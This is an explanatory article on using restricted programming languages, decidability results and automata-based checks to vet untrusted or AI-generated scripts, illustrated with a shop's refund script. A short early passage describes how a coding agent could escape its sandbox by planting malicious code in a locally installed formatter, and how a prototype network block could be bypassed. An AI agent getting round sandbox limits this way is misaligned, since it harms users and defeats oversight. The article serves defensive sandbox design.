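# Restricted programming languages as sandboxes for untrusted and AI-generated code

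## Untrusted code and the limits of checking it in advance

A restricted programming language leaves out some features of general-purpose languages such as Python or JavaScript, most often loops that can run forever. Some programs can't be written in such a language, but anyone who receives a program written in it can often establish more about the program before running it. This matters most for *untrusted code*, meaning a program whose author, human or AI model, the recipient has no reason to trust. The *host* is the system that receives the program text, decides whether to run it, and runs it. Examples include a web browser, which runs the scripts that arrive with each page, and a company's system that lets an AI model write and run small programs on its servers. A *sandbox* is any arrangement that limits what untrusted code can do to the host or the outside world.

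Most sandboxes in use limit a program's access to files, network addresses and tools. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands on developers' own laptops. According to the OpenAI engineer Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the agent has a real user's permissions by default, so it could do anything that the user could do. To sandbox it, the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and every further process that the command starts inherits them. In the default mode, Codex can read files almost anywhere, but it can write only inside the project folder and use the internet only if the user allows it. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a stricter set-up inside the company, which lists the domains that the agent may and may not reach and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

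Access limits work for programs in any language, but they are hard to build well. Wiesen's first Windows prototype blocked the network by pointing the usual settings at a dead address, so any program that ignored those settings and opened its own connection would have reached the network. The later version runs commands under a separate user account behind a firewall rule. Even a limit that cannot be bypassed leaves the program free to misuse the access it has. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes how an agent with permission to write in a project folder could plant malicious code in a locally installed formatting tool, which the user's editor might later run outside the sandbox.

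A limit on the language applies before the program runs. The host accepts only programs written in a language that cannot express certain behaviour, or one restricted enough that an algorithm can reliably determine from the text what the program will do. Neither kind of limit replaces the other. A program without loops can still e-mail a customer database to a stranger if the host gives it access to the database and a mail tool.

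### The refund script

Suppose an online shop has an AI model write small scripts that deal with complaints about lost parcels. The shop's server is the host. It offers three tools, and a script acts on the world only through a *tool call*, a request for an action outside the program itself. One script reads:

```
def refund_script(request):
    send_mail(request.address, "We have received your complaint.")
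    record = read_record(request.customer)
    for order in record.orders:
        if order.lost:
            issue_refund(order, min(order.price, 100))
```

Customer records are private. Before running a script like this one, the shop would like answers to five questions:

1. Does it halt on every input?
2. Does it finish within a stated polynomial number of steps, say n² steps when the request and the record together have length n?
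3. Does it ever send mail after reading a private record?
4. Is every refund at most 100?
5. Does it behave exactly like an approved script, one that a member of staff has already read and passed?

A programmer can answer nearly all of these questions about the six lines above in a minute. The loop runs once for each order and then stops. The only e-mail goes out before the script opens the record. The call to `min` caps each refund. Question 5 depends on the approved script, but comparing two texts this short would not take long. However, the shop does not choose the text. The next script may be four thousand lines long, from a model that has made a mistake or one that an attacker has manipulated, so the shop needs a method that works on any script it receives.

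### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

A question about programs is *decidable* for a language if one algorithm always finishes with the correct yes or no answer for every program in the language. It is *semi-decidable* if an algorithm confirms every yes in finite time but may run forever when the answer is no. The University of Scranton's computability course notes, *Notes on Webber's Chapter 18*, make the same distinction between methods in a program. A recognition method returns true for exactly the right inputs and either returns false or never returns for the rest. A decision method is a recognition method that always halts.

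For the mail question, the shop could simulate a script on a growing collection of made-up inputs, running the first input for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. If any input leads the script to send mail after reading a record, the simulation will eventually find it, so "this script leaks" is semi-decidable. But the shop needs to know that the script does not leak, and the simulation can never confirm that. Simulation can likewise find any violation of the refund cap or the time limit in finite time, but it cannot confirm that a script always complies. Halting on every input is even harder to check, because simulation can confirm neither that infinitely many inputs all lead to a halt nor that a run still going after a billion steps will go on forever. A host can stop any program with a step limit, a counter that ends the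 run after a set amount of work, but this does not show whether the program would have halted on its own.

The other distinction is between behavioural and syntactic properties. A *behavioural property* depends only on what a program does, so if two programs behave the same way, either both have it or neither does. The refund script's behaviour is the sequence of tool calls it makes on each input, including their contents, and whether it halts. The input includes what the tools send back. A *syntactic property* can be read directly from the program text, such as whether the name `send_mail` occurs in it. Halting, the mail rule, the refund cap and equivalence with an approved script are all behavioural. The time limit is not behavioural under this definition, because a fast script and a slow one can make the same calls.

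### The halting problem and the mail question

A *Turing-complete* language can express every computable function, and therefore also programs that never halt. Python is one, if we ignore the finite memory of real machines. For such a language no algorithm decides whether a given program halts on a given input. This is the halting problem, and the proof is short. Suppose that somebody has written a function `halts(p, x)` which always finishes and correctly reports whether program p halts on input x. Then anybody can write this:

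```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        return
```

Programs are text, so `contrary` can take its own text as input. If `halts` reports that `contrary` halts on that input, `contrary` loops forever. If `halts` reports that it does not halt, `contrary` returns at once. The report is wrong in both cases, so the function `halts` cannot exist.

The mail question inherits the difficulty. Let A be any program that makes no tool calls, and x any input for it. Paste A into a script between the reading of a record and the sending of an e-mail:

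```
def suspect(request):
    record = read_record(request.customer)
    A(x)
    send_mail(request.address, record.notes)
```

The script reaches its last line, and so sends mail after reading a private record, if and only if A halts on x. Suppose the shop had an algorithm that decided the mail question for every script. One could then find out whether A halts on x by assembling the text of `suspect` and giving it to the algorithm, without running the script. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no algorithm can decide the mail question for every script in a Turing-complete language.

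For example, suppose A goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists. A checker that gave the right verdict on this version of `suspect` would settle the conjecture.

The result closely resembles the oldest one in the field. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) explains that Alan Turing, in 1936, proved the undecidability of the printing problem, which asks whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. He showed that a method for solving it would also decide whether a machine prints infinitely many symbols, a question he had already shown to be undecidable. His paper does not discuss halting by name, but the halting and printing problems reduce easily to each other, since printing a special symbol can serve as the signal to halt. The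 shop's question is nearly the same as the printing problem, with "sends mail after reading a record" in place of "prints the symbol".

### Rice's theorem

The same construction works for properties other than sending mail. Ending the program with `issue_refund(order, 101)` shows that no checker can always decide whether a script will exceed the refund cap. Putting a copy of the approved script after A shows the same for whether a script is equivalent to the approved one. More generally, by Rice's theorem, every non-trivial behavioural property of programs in a Turing-complete language is undecidable. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do.

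The proof uses the same trick again. It starts with a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. Suppose that `idle`, the program that loops forever and makes no tool calls, lacks the property, and let B be any program that has it. For any program A without tool calls and any input x, let C be the program that runs A on x and then does whatever B does.

- If A halts on x, C behaves exactly like B, so C has the property.
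- If A does not halt on x, C behaves exactly like `idle`, so C lacks it.

An algorithm that could decide whether a program has the property could be run on C to decide whether A halts on x. Since the halting problem is undecidable, no such algorithm exists. If `idle` has the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property, and an algorithm that decides one also decides the other. The refund cap is such a case, because a program that never issues a refund never issues one above 100.

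Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that no general method can tell, from a program that lists the members of a set of numbers, whether the set has a given property, unless all such sets have it or none do. The result is now usually stated in terms of programs and their results. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) proves this version for a small language with while-loops and gives as an example the security property that a program leaves a certain part of memory untouched.

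Questions outside the theorem's scope may be decidable or undecidable. The time limit in question 2 is undecidable too, but proving it takes a separate construction. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) cites Landi's result about a program's internal workings, that no algorithm decides in general whether two pointers in a program can ever refer to the same memory address. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College include a decidable question, whether a machine ever uses more than 500 cells of its tape on a given input. The machine has only finitely many configurations within 500 cells, so a simulation of it must eventually halt, exceed the limit, or repeat a configuration.

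### Ways around the theorem

Rice's theorem rules out only an algorithm that always finishes and is right about every program in a Turing-complete language. A host still has three options.

It is possible to verify one particular program. Rice acknowledged this: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." In 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made the same point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which answers a paper that used the halting problem to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligent AI. The response reproduces the core of that argument as a few lines of code, an arbitrary program followed by an unsafe function, much like `suspect` above. It then compares the situation with mathematics, where no procedure proves or refutes every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. This is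 correct, and engineers do verify substantial programs. CSER also observes that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, but a hostile author may well make that effort. Somebody also has to find the proof for each new script, and the shop's server has to accept or reject the script within seconds.

The host can instead accept mistakes in one direction. A *sound checker* never accepts a program that breaks the rule. A *false rejection* is a program that a sound checker refuses even though it obeys the rule. For the mail rule, a very crude checker refuses every script whose text contains `send_mail`. It is sound as long as the language has no other way to reach the tool, such as assembling its name from pieces while the program runs. This checker refuses the refund script, even though that script sends only an acknowledgement, and does so before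 it opens the record. A finer checker would look at the order of the calls and accept the refund script. But any sound checker that always finishes must refuse some harmless scripts, because one that didn't would decide the mail question.

Programmers already accept some false rejections from type systems, which check a program before it runs for errors such as dividing a word by a number. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives the example of a function that takes an argument x and applies x to itself. The function is harmless, but common type systems reject it because they can find no consistent type for x. The same work notes that many practical analysers give up strict soundness and aim to be mostly sound, and says that whether this is reasonable depends on the context. It seems a poor choice for a host that receives untrusted code, since an attacker can search for the cases the analyser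 misses. False alarms also cause problems. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity* warns that a developer may overlook the real flaw among many reports of flaws that do not exist. If the host acts on the reports automatically, with no developer reading them, false alarms lead it to refuse harmless scripts.

The remaining option is to weaken the language. Both proofs above require a language that can express A, an arbitrary program that might never halt. If the language cannot express A, nobody can submit the script `suspect`, and the argument does not apply.

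Restricting the language does not make every question about its programs decidable. On the last page of the 1953 paper, Rice points out that restricting programs to primitive recursive functions, those computable using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed on entry, does not help with questions about the set of values a program lists. A weak program can imitate a strong one slowly. Its k-th output is whatever the strong program has newly found by its k-th step, or a value already known to be in the set if there is nothing new. Each output takes a bounded amount of work, and the whole list contains the same values. A host's gain from using a weaker language therefore depends on both the language and the question.

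The table lists the main kinds of language from weakest to strongest. The examples in its top three rows are standard, and lecture slides from the University of Scranton also use them to separate classes of problems.

| Kind of language | What a program has to work with | A task within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state | A fixed, finite number of memory states, whatever the length of the input | Check that a text consists of some a's and then some b's |
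| Pushdown | Finitely many states plus a stack, a pile of any height on which only the top item is in reach | Check that the a's and the b's are equal in number |
| Primitive recursive | Data of any size, and loops whose number of rounds is fixed on entry | Check equal runs of a's, b's and c's |
| All halting languages | Any set of constructs under which every program halts on every input | Compute the Ackermann function, a standard example that fixed-round loops cannot compute |
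| Turing-complete | Unlimited loops and unlimited memory | Run any program, given its text |

The fourth row is a family of languages that includes the primitive recursive languages. The third row is enough for the refund script, because the script's only loop runs once per order and the number of orders is known when the loop begins.

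## Finite-state programs

In the weakest languages of the table, a program has a fixed number of memory states. The standard model is the *finite automaton*. It has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a transition table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. The automaton reads a text one symbol at a time, follows the transition table, and accepts the text if it finishes in an accepting state. In a *deterministic* automaton, the transition table always gives exactly one next state. A *nondeterministic* automaton may have a choice of next states, and it accepts a text if some series of choices ends in an accepting state.

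A *finite-state program* is an automaton that can also emit events, such as tool calls. In each state, it reads one input symbol, emits one event, or halts.

A set of texts is a *regular language* if some finite automaton accepts exactly those texts. A host can require incoming data to belong to a regular language, for example by insisting that every order number has eight digits. The program that processes the data may still be any Python program. Or the host can require the programs themselves to be finite-state, so that the sequences of events a program can produce form a regular language.

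A programming language with a simple grammar can still be computationally powerful. For example, a language might have two instructions, "add 1 to register r" and "if register r is zero, go to line k, otherwise subtract 1 from it", with one instruction on each line. A finite automaton can check that a text has this form, but the language is Turing-complete if the registers can hold numbers of any size.

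### No mail after a private read

The refund script is not quite a finite-state program, because a price can be a number of any size. Suppose the shop offers a small finite-state language instead. In this language the tool `read` delivers a customer's record one order at a time, as the symbol `lost` or `fine` for each order and then `end`. The tool `refund` applies to the current order and enforces the cap of 100 itself. The refund script then has five states:

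```
0 --mail--> 1 --read--> 2 --end--> 4 (halted)

2 --fine--> 2
2 --lost--> 3 --refund--> 2
```

The labels `mail`, `read` and `refund` are calls the script makes, and the other three are inputs it receives. A *trace* is the sequence of labels along a run, finished or unfinished.

The mail rule is an automaton too. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, drew nearly the same one in 2000 for a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. His version has two states and simply lacks a move for the forbidden message. Adding a third state makes the violation explicit:

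```
unread --read--> seen --mail--> broken
```

Every other label leaves the state unchanged. The rule automaton accepts a trace if the trace leaves it in `unread` or `seen`. The shop wants to know whether the automaton accepts every trace of the script. The host can answer this *inclusion* question in three steps.

1. *Complement.* Swap the accepting and non-accepting states of the rule automaton. It now accepts exactly the traces that break the rule, which are those that end in `broken`.
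2. *Product.* Combine the script and the complemented rule into one automaton whose states are pairs, one state from each. It starts from the pair of start states, and each label moves both halves of the pair at once.
3. *Emptiness.* Search the graph of pairs from the start. If the search never reaches a pair containing `broken`, no trace breaks the rule. If it does reach one, the path to that pair is a trace that breaks the rule.

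For the refund script, the search finds these moves:

| Current pair | Label | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| (0, unread) | mail | (1, unread) |
| (1, unread) | read | (2, seen) |
| (2, seen) | fine | (2, seen) |
| (2, seen) | lost | (3, seen) |
| (3, seen) | refund | (2, seen) |
| (2, seen) | end | (4, seen) |

The search reaches five of the fifteen possible pairs, and none of the five contains `broken`. The script therefore satisfies the rule on every record, however many orders the record lists, which simulation could not have confirmed.

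Suppose another script confirms each refund by e-mail. It has a sixth state, and after a lost order it moves `3 --refund--> 5 --mail--> 2`. The search reaches the pair (5, seen), from which `mail` leads to (2, broken). The path gives the offending trace: mail, read, lost, refund, mail. The shop can refuse the script and send its author this trace as the reason.

The refusal may seem harsh if the second e-mail contains only the words "We have sent your refund." The shop wants to prevent the disclosure of private data, and the order of the calls is a stand-in for that. Schneider explains that any mechanism that judges runs one at a time needs such a stand-in. Whether information flows from x to y in one run depends partly on the values that y takes in other possible runs, so no test of single runs can capture it exactly, and the mechanism has to enforce a stricter rule. Schneider used his automata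 to stop programs as they run, whereas the product construction applies the same kind of automaton before the program starts.

The method also handles the refund cap when the script chooses the amounts itself, as long as amounts have a maximum size. Each possible amount gets its own label, and the rule automaton moves to `broken` on the label for any amount above 100. If the script reads a finite request and a finite record once each, it can fail to halt only by entering a loop that reads no input, and a graph search finds every such loop.

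### Comparing a script with an approved one

The shop's fifth question, whether a script behaves exactly like an approved one, is an equivalence question. Two inclusion checks, one in each direction, would answer it, but the product of a program with n states and one with m states can have n × m pairs. For deterministic automata, an algorithm that Hopcroft and Karp published in 1971 checks far fewer pairs in the worst case by merging states that must behave alike. Adapted to the shop's programs, it works as follows.

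1. Put the two start states into one group, and write the pair on a to-do list.
2. Take a pair off the list. If one state has halted and the other has not, or if one allows a move that the other lacks, the programs differ and the algorithm stops.
3. Otherwise follow each label from both states. If the two next states are not yet in the same group, merge their groups and add the new pair to the list.
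4. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty. The programs are then equivalent.

Suppose the approved script deals with the first order before its loop begins, so that it has one more state than the refund script:

```
A --mail--> B --read--> C

C --fine--> D      C --lost--> E      C --end--> F (halted)
D --fine--> D      D --lost--> E      D --end--> F
E --refund--> D
```

The algorithm merges 0 with A, 1 with B and 2 with C. From 2 and C, the label `fine` leads to 2 and D, so D joins the group of 2 and C. The labels `lost` and `end` lead the algorithm to merge 3 with E and 4 with F. Every further move leads to two states already in the same group, so the algorithm stops after six merges, which shows that the scripts behave identically.

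Each merge leaves one group fewer, so the algorithm can make at most n + m − 1 merges. *Sound up-to techniques and Complete abstract domains* (2018) describes it as an improvement on a naive comparison because it skips any pair whose equivalence already follows from earlier merges. Each state either points to another state in its group or serves as the group's representative. *Symbolic Algorithms for Language Equivalence and Kleene Algebra with Tests* (2014) explains that merging two groups then takes a single new pointer. *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (2009) gives a worst-case time on the order of k(n + m) + 3(n + m)α(n + m), where k is the number of symbols. α comes from an inverse of the Ackermann function and grows so slowly that the running time is nearly linear. Another method shrinks each automaton to the smallest equivalent one and compares the results. *Evaluating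 Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (2025) mentions both methods and notes that equivalence checking is used in verification and in building compilers.

### How the number of states grows

Equivalence is *PSPACE-complete* for nondeterministic automata and for regular expressions, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem. The textbook method first converts each automaton into a deterministic one whose states are sets of the original states, so an automaton with n states can become one with up to 2ⁿ. Refinements of the merging idea avoid much of this work on some automata, but not on all.

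The shop's rule check mostly avoids the problem because it complements only the rule. Swapping accepting and non-accepting states gives the complement only if the automaton is deterministic, but the shop can write its rules as small deterministic automata. It can then check even a nondeterministic program in time roughly proportional to the size of the program times the size of the rule.

Variables are a more serious difficulty, because a program with b bits of memory can have up to 2ᵇ memory states. Storing a single 16-bit price can multiply the number of states by 65,536. Dullien points out in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* that every real program runs on a machine with finite memory and so is, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine. His example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each paired with a secret, where every password and secret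 is a 32-bit number. The possible contents of its memory give it more than 2 to the power of 265,000 states.

The halting problem is therefore decidable for Python on an actual laptop, but this has no practical use. For example, the Goldbach search from the first section becomes finite-state if it stops at 2⁶⁴, but a graph search would have to go through the same states as the program, one even number after another, and would take at least as long as running it. A finite-state language therefore helps a host only if the programs are small, or if their states follow patterns that a checker can exploit. *Symbolic Algorithms for Language Equivalence* exploits such patterns with binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that can describe a very large number of cases at once.

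### Adding a stack

A program with a stack can have procedures that call themselves. The shop might want this for parcels that contain smaller parcels, nested to any depth. The stack can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many configurations and an ordinary graph search may never finish.

The host can still check the mail rule. It runs the rule automaton alongside the program, as before, and computes a summary for each procedure. The summary pairs each state the rule automaton can be in when the procedure begins with the states it can be in when the procedure returns. The host starts with runs that make no further calls, then adds runs whose inner calls it has already summarised, and repeats this until no new pairs appear. With three rule states, a procedure can have at most nine pairs, so the process must end. The host then checks whether `broken` is reachable, using a graph search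 that can either step into a call or use a summary to jump over it. The same method works for any rule that a finite automaton can express.

No algorithm can decide whether two *context-free grammars* generate the same language. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing symbols with strings of symbols, and such grammars generate exactly the languages that pushdown automata accept. One proof of undecidability uses the halting problem. A run of a program A on an input x can be written as a sequence of memory snapshots, with every second snapshot written backwards. A text is not a complete halting run if it begins wrongly, ends wrongly, or contains two neighbouring snapshots that do not fit together. A nondeterministic pushdown automaton can guess where two snapshots do not fit and confirm it, because a stack returns a snapshot in reverse order. So there is a grammar that generates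 exactly the texts that are *not* halting runs of A on x. This grammar generates all texts if and only if A does not halt on x. An algorithm that could compare it with a grammar that generates all texts would therefore solve the halting problem.

The proof relies on guessing, so it does not apply to deterministic pushdown automata. *Dividing Line between Decidable PDA's and Undecidable Ones* (Fu and Yin, 2014) reports that it took 30 years until Géraud Sénizergues proved that equivalence is decidable for these. *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars* (Jančar, 2010) notes that he received the Gödel Prize for this in 2002, and gives a shorter proof. Inclusion is undecidable even for deterministic pushdown automata, so an algorithm can decide whether two of these programs behave identically but not, in general, whether one does only what the other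 may do.

Decidability is of little practical help here either. *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (2018) describes the complexity of deciding equivalence for deterministic pushdown automata as far from clear. The best upper bound it reports is a tower of exponentials whose height depends on the input. Programs that can make nondeterministic choices can be compared move by move, using a stricter test called bisimilarity. *Bisimulation Equivalence of First-Order Grammars is ACKERMANN-Complete* (2019) shows that bisimilarity is decidable for a broad class of pushdown programs, but that the computation needed in the worst case grows like the Ackermann function. If the shop allowed recursion in its scripts, it could keep its mail rule, but it would have no practical general method for comparing a script with an approved one.

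### Kleene algebra with tests and NetKAT

The shop can also compare programs in a stronger language if it ignores what the individual statements do. Kappé (2025), in *On Propositional Program Equivalence (extended abstract)*, calls two programs propositionally equivalent if they have the same effect whatever their basic statements and tests mean. His main example is a pair of procedures that visit every node of a binary tree in order. With letters for the statements and tests, they are:

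```
e; while b do f; while c do { g; while b do f }

e; while (b or c) do { if b then f else g }
```

Both programs start with e, then do f whenever b is true, do g when only c is true, and stop when neither is true. They are equivalent for any choice of e, f, g, b and c, so anyone who trusts the first program can trust the second without understanding binary trees.

*Kleene algebra with tests* turns such programs into formulas that resemble regular expressions. A dot stands for "and then", a plus for a free choice, and a star for any number of repetitions. A test used as a statement does nothing if it is true and abandons the run if it is false. The branch `if b then e else f` becomes b·e + ¬b·f, and the loop `while b do e` becomes (b·e)*·¬b. Each possible run of a formula is a text that alternates between actions and lists of which tests are true at that moment. As Kappé explains, two formulas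 agree under every interpretation exactly when they have the same set of texts. These sets are regular, so a checker can compare two formulas by converting them into automata.

Deciding whether two programs are equivalent is PSPACE-complete for full Kleene algebra with tests. *Guarded Kleene Algebra with Tests* (Smolka, Foster et al., 2019) restricts choice and repetition to `if` and `while`, and shows that equivalence can then be decided in almost linear time. The automata for these programs are deterministic and proportional in size to the program, so the merging algorithm applies directly. The bound assumes a fixed number of different tests, because t tests have 2ᵗ combinations of truth values and comparing two complicated conditions is already a hard problem.

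This gives the shop a sound checker for question 5, even for scripts in a Turing-complete language. If a script is propositionally equivalent to the approved one, the two behave alike no matter what the tools do. However, the checker will also reject some scripts that behave like the approved one. For example, a script might write the refund cap as `if order.price > 100` instead of `min(order.price, 100)`. Showing that the two scripts are equivalent requires some arithmetic, and the algebra treats both expressions as meaningless symbols.

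Anderson and colleagues introduced NetKAT, a language for describing computer networks, in 2014. Its tests compare a field in a packet's header with a value, and its actions change a field. A program describes what each switch does with a packet and how the network is cabled. To check whether traffic from a guest network can ever reach a payroll server, an operator writes a program that admits only guest packets, sends them through the network any number of times, and keeps only those that arrive at the server. If this program is equivalent to one that drops every packet, no guest traffic can reach the server. Headers have a fixed number of bits, so equivalence is decidable, and the operator can check a configuration from an untrusted source before installing it.

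Practical tools avoid listing every possible header because there are so many. *KATch* (Moeller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) presents a verifier for NetKAT that works on symbolic descriptions instead. An erratum corrects a mistake in a procedure in the appendix and in its correctness proof. Users of any decision procedure rely on such details being right. *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) presents one of several extensions to NetKAT.

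### Language-theoretic security

Weak languages can also protect programs that receive untrusted data. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) argue in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* that many security holes arise because a program accepts inputs in a more complicated language than it needs. Their approach, LangSec, treats checking an input as deciding whether a text belongs to a language. They distinguish this from building security rules into a programming language, since a program written in a safe language can still misread its input. But the two are related. Dullien argues that sending input to a machine is a form of programming it, because each input selects the next change of state.

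One recommendation from Sassaman and colleagues, with the slogan "Starve the Turing beast", is that designers should choose the weakest input language that does the job and make the parser, the part of the program that reads the input, no more powerful than that language requires. They treat computing power as a privilege that designers should grant as sparingly as access to files. For instance, they object that the web page languages HTML5 and CSS are Turing-complete when combined, although HTML4 was not.

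The other recommendation is that all parts of a system should interpret a message in the same way. If the authority that signs a website's certificate reads one name in it and the browser reads another, an attacker may be able to obtain a valid certificate for somebody else's site. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars define the same language if they are regular or deterministic context-free, but no general algorithm exists for nondeterministic context-free grammars or more powerful classes. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that protocols should use only regular or deterministic context-free languages. They also claim that no good-enough engineering solution exists for the more powerful classes, but this doesn't follow from the theorems, since a programmer may still be able to prove that two particular parsers agree.

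The line between the classes is also less clear in practice than their account suggests. They say a format is beyond context-free grammars if one value in it determines the structure of another part, which would include every message that states its own length. *A Language-theoretic View on Network Protocols* (Ganty, Köpf and Valero, 2016) shows that this holds only if the length can be arbitrarily large. If the length has a fixed maximum, the language is regular. However, an automaton for a 16-bit length field must distinguish 65,536 cases, while a context-free grammar grows only in proportion to the number of digits. The paper still supports the LangSec programme, because its checker for a large part of HTTP, built entirely from context-free grammars and regular expressions, performed competitively with an existing hand-written one.

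*LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) accepts the diagnosis but criticises the field for concentrating on parser bugs. In a second group of attacks, every parser works correctly. For example, a web application pastes a visitor's text into a database query, the text contains database commands, and the database runs them as designed. Poll calls such weaknesses forwarding flaws, because the application passes the input on to a system with more power than the visitor should have. His first remedy is still a weaker language. The application can fix the query in advance and leave only marked gaps for data, so nothing a visitor types can act as a command. He also recommends giving each kind of text its own data type, so a programmer cannot mistake a visitor's message for part of a query.

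Limiting a language to finite-state programs does not by itself protect a host whose own software has a flaw. Dullien describes two implementations of the same finite-state machine, his password server, and an attacker who can flip a single bit in the server's memory. The attacker can extract a secret from the version that stores its data in linked lists, but Dullien argues that the attacker gains no significant advantage against the version that uses a plain array. Security researchers have often shown how serious a flaw is by demonstrating that an attacker could use it to perform arbitrary computations. Dullien considers this the wrong test, since an attacker needs only enough power to break one security rule.

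## Programs that always halt

A host can restrict only a program's loops, instead of its memory, and allow numbers of any size. If the number of iterations of every loop is fixed when the loop begins, every program halts. The answer to the shop's first question, whether a script halts, is then always yes. The restriction helps much less with the shop's questions about mail, refunds and equivalence.

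### The LOOP language

In 1967 Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs*, described a language that has only loops of this kind. A LOOP program works on *registers*, each of which holds a whole number from 0 upwards. It has five instructions:

- `X = Y` copies the number in Y into X.
- `X = X + 1` adds one to X.
- `X = 0` clears X.
- `LOOP X` and `END` enclose a block of instructions. The block runs as many times as the number that X held when the loop began.

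This program doubles X:

```
LOOP X
    X = X + 1
END
```

If X holds 5, the block runs five times and leaves X at 10. X grows during the loop, but the number of rounds stays at five. If the computer reread X after each round, the loop would never end.

LOOP has no instruction for subtraction, but Meyer and Ritchie give a program for it:

```
LOOP Y
    A = 0
    LOOP X
        X = A
        A = A + 1
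    END
END
```

The inner loop lowers X by one. A counts the rounds, and each round sets X to the value A had before that round's increase, so after x rounds X holds x − 1. If X is 0, the inner loop does not run and X stays 0. The outer loop repeats this y times. The result, written x ∸ y, is x − y, or 0 if y is larger than x. The refund script's cap, min(p, 100), can be computed with two such subtractions as p ∸ (p ∸ 100). A price of 130 becomes 130 − 30 = 100, and a price of 40 becomes 40 − 0 = 40.

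A loop can also serve as an `if`, because `LOOP F` skips its block when register F holds 0 and runs it once when F holds 1.

The proof that every LOOP program halts is an induction on how the program is built.

1. Copying, adding one and clearing each take a single step.
2. If the programs P and Q both halt whatever the registers contain, then so does P followed by Q.
3. If P halts whatever the registers contain, then so does the loop `LOOP X`, P, `END`. The loop begins with some number x in X and runs P exactly x times. Each of these runs halts, whatever the earlier runs left in the registers.

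Every LOOP program consists of these parts, so every LOOP program halts on every input. The shop's scripts also make tool calls. The proof covers these scripts if each call counts as a basic instruction and always returns. A script in any language could wait forever for a mail server that never answers.

Dennis Ritchie, who later created the programming language C, developed the idea further in a draft of his doctoral thesis, *Program Structure and Computational Complexity*. The draft contrasts the idea with earlier theories that considered only computations within some limit on time or memory. Those theories imposed the limit from outside, much as a host does with a step limit. By contrast, it is a theorem about the LOOP language that every program has a limit on every input, though the limit can be astronomically large.

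Meyer and Ritchie also proved that LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. Mathematicians define these functions without mentioning programs. They start with the constant 0, the function that adds one, and the functions that pick out one of several inputs. They then build new functions by feeding results into one another and by *primitive recursion*, which defines a function f from two functions g and h that are already available:

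```
f(x, 0)     = g(x)
f(x, y + 1) = h(x, y, f(x, y))
```

A LOOP program for f computes g(x) and then runs a loop y times, applying h to the latest result each time. LOOP programs can compute a large class of functions. Meyer and Ritchie mention multiplication, exponentiation, the x-th prime number and the x-th decimal digit of sin(½), and they remark that finding a function outside the class takes some care. A single number can also encode a text or a list, so LOOP programs can in principle process customer records.

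### Other halting languages

LOOP is too awkward for real scripts, but some easier languages also guarantee that programs halt. In BlooP, which Douglas Hofstadter described in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), every loop has a maximum number of iterations set before it begins, though it may stop early. A procedure may call only procedures defined before it, so no procedure can call itself, directly or through others.

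David Turner's total functional programming, which he set out in a 2004 article, has no loops at all. Functions repeat work by calling themselves, and such a call must pass on a smaller part of the argument that the function received. A function that adds up prices might read:

```
total(empty list)               = 0
total(order followed by rest)   = order.price + total(rest)
```

The call passes on `rest`, which is part of the original list. Lists are finite, so the calls must end. A function must also handle every possible form of its argument, so that it never gets stuck on a forgotten case. Finally, a data type's values can't contain functions that take that same type as an argument, because a program could then apply a function to itself and run forever without any visible recursion. A compiler can check all these rules from the program's text.

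Turner's system lets functions take other functions as arguments, so it can express some functions that are not primitive recursive, including the Ackermann function. It also treats endless streams separately from finite data, which lets a server answer requests indefinitely as long as it produces each answer in finite time.

### A halting script that no algorithm can check

The proof in the first section placed an arbitrary program A between reading a record and sending an e-mail. A halting language cannot express that script, since A may run forever. But it can express a script that runs A for up to n steps and stops if A has not finished, which makes the mail question undecidable again.

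Ritchie's thesis uses a LOOP program that simulates a *Turing machine*, the simple model of a computer from Turing's 1936 paper, for a given number of steps. The construction is easier to follow for the two-instruction register language from the previous section, which can do everything a Turing machine can. Let M be any program in that language, with its input already in its registers. The LOOP program that simulates M uses a technique that Meyer and Ritchie sketch for a related proof. It keeps a copy of M's registers and a flag for each line of M. F4, for example, is 1 if line 4 runs next and 0 otherwise. Another flag, H, becomes 1 when M halts.

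In each round, the LOOP program goes through all the lines of M, but only the line whose flag is 1 has any effect on M's registers. Suppose line 4 reads "if register R is zero, go to line 7, otherwise subtract 1 from it". Its block is:

```
Z = 1
A = 0
B = 0
LOOP R
    Z = 0
    B = A
    A = A + 1
END

J = 0
LOOP F4
    R = B
    J = Z
    G5 = 1
END

LOOP J
    G5 = 0
    G7 = 1
END
```

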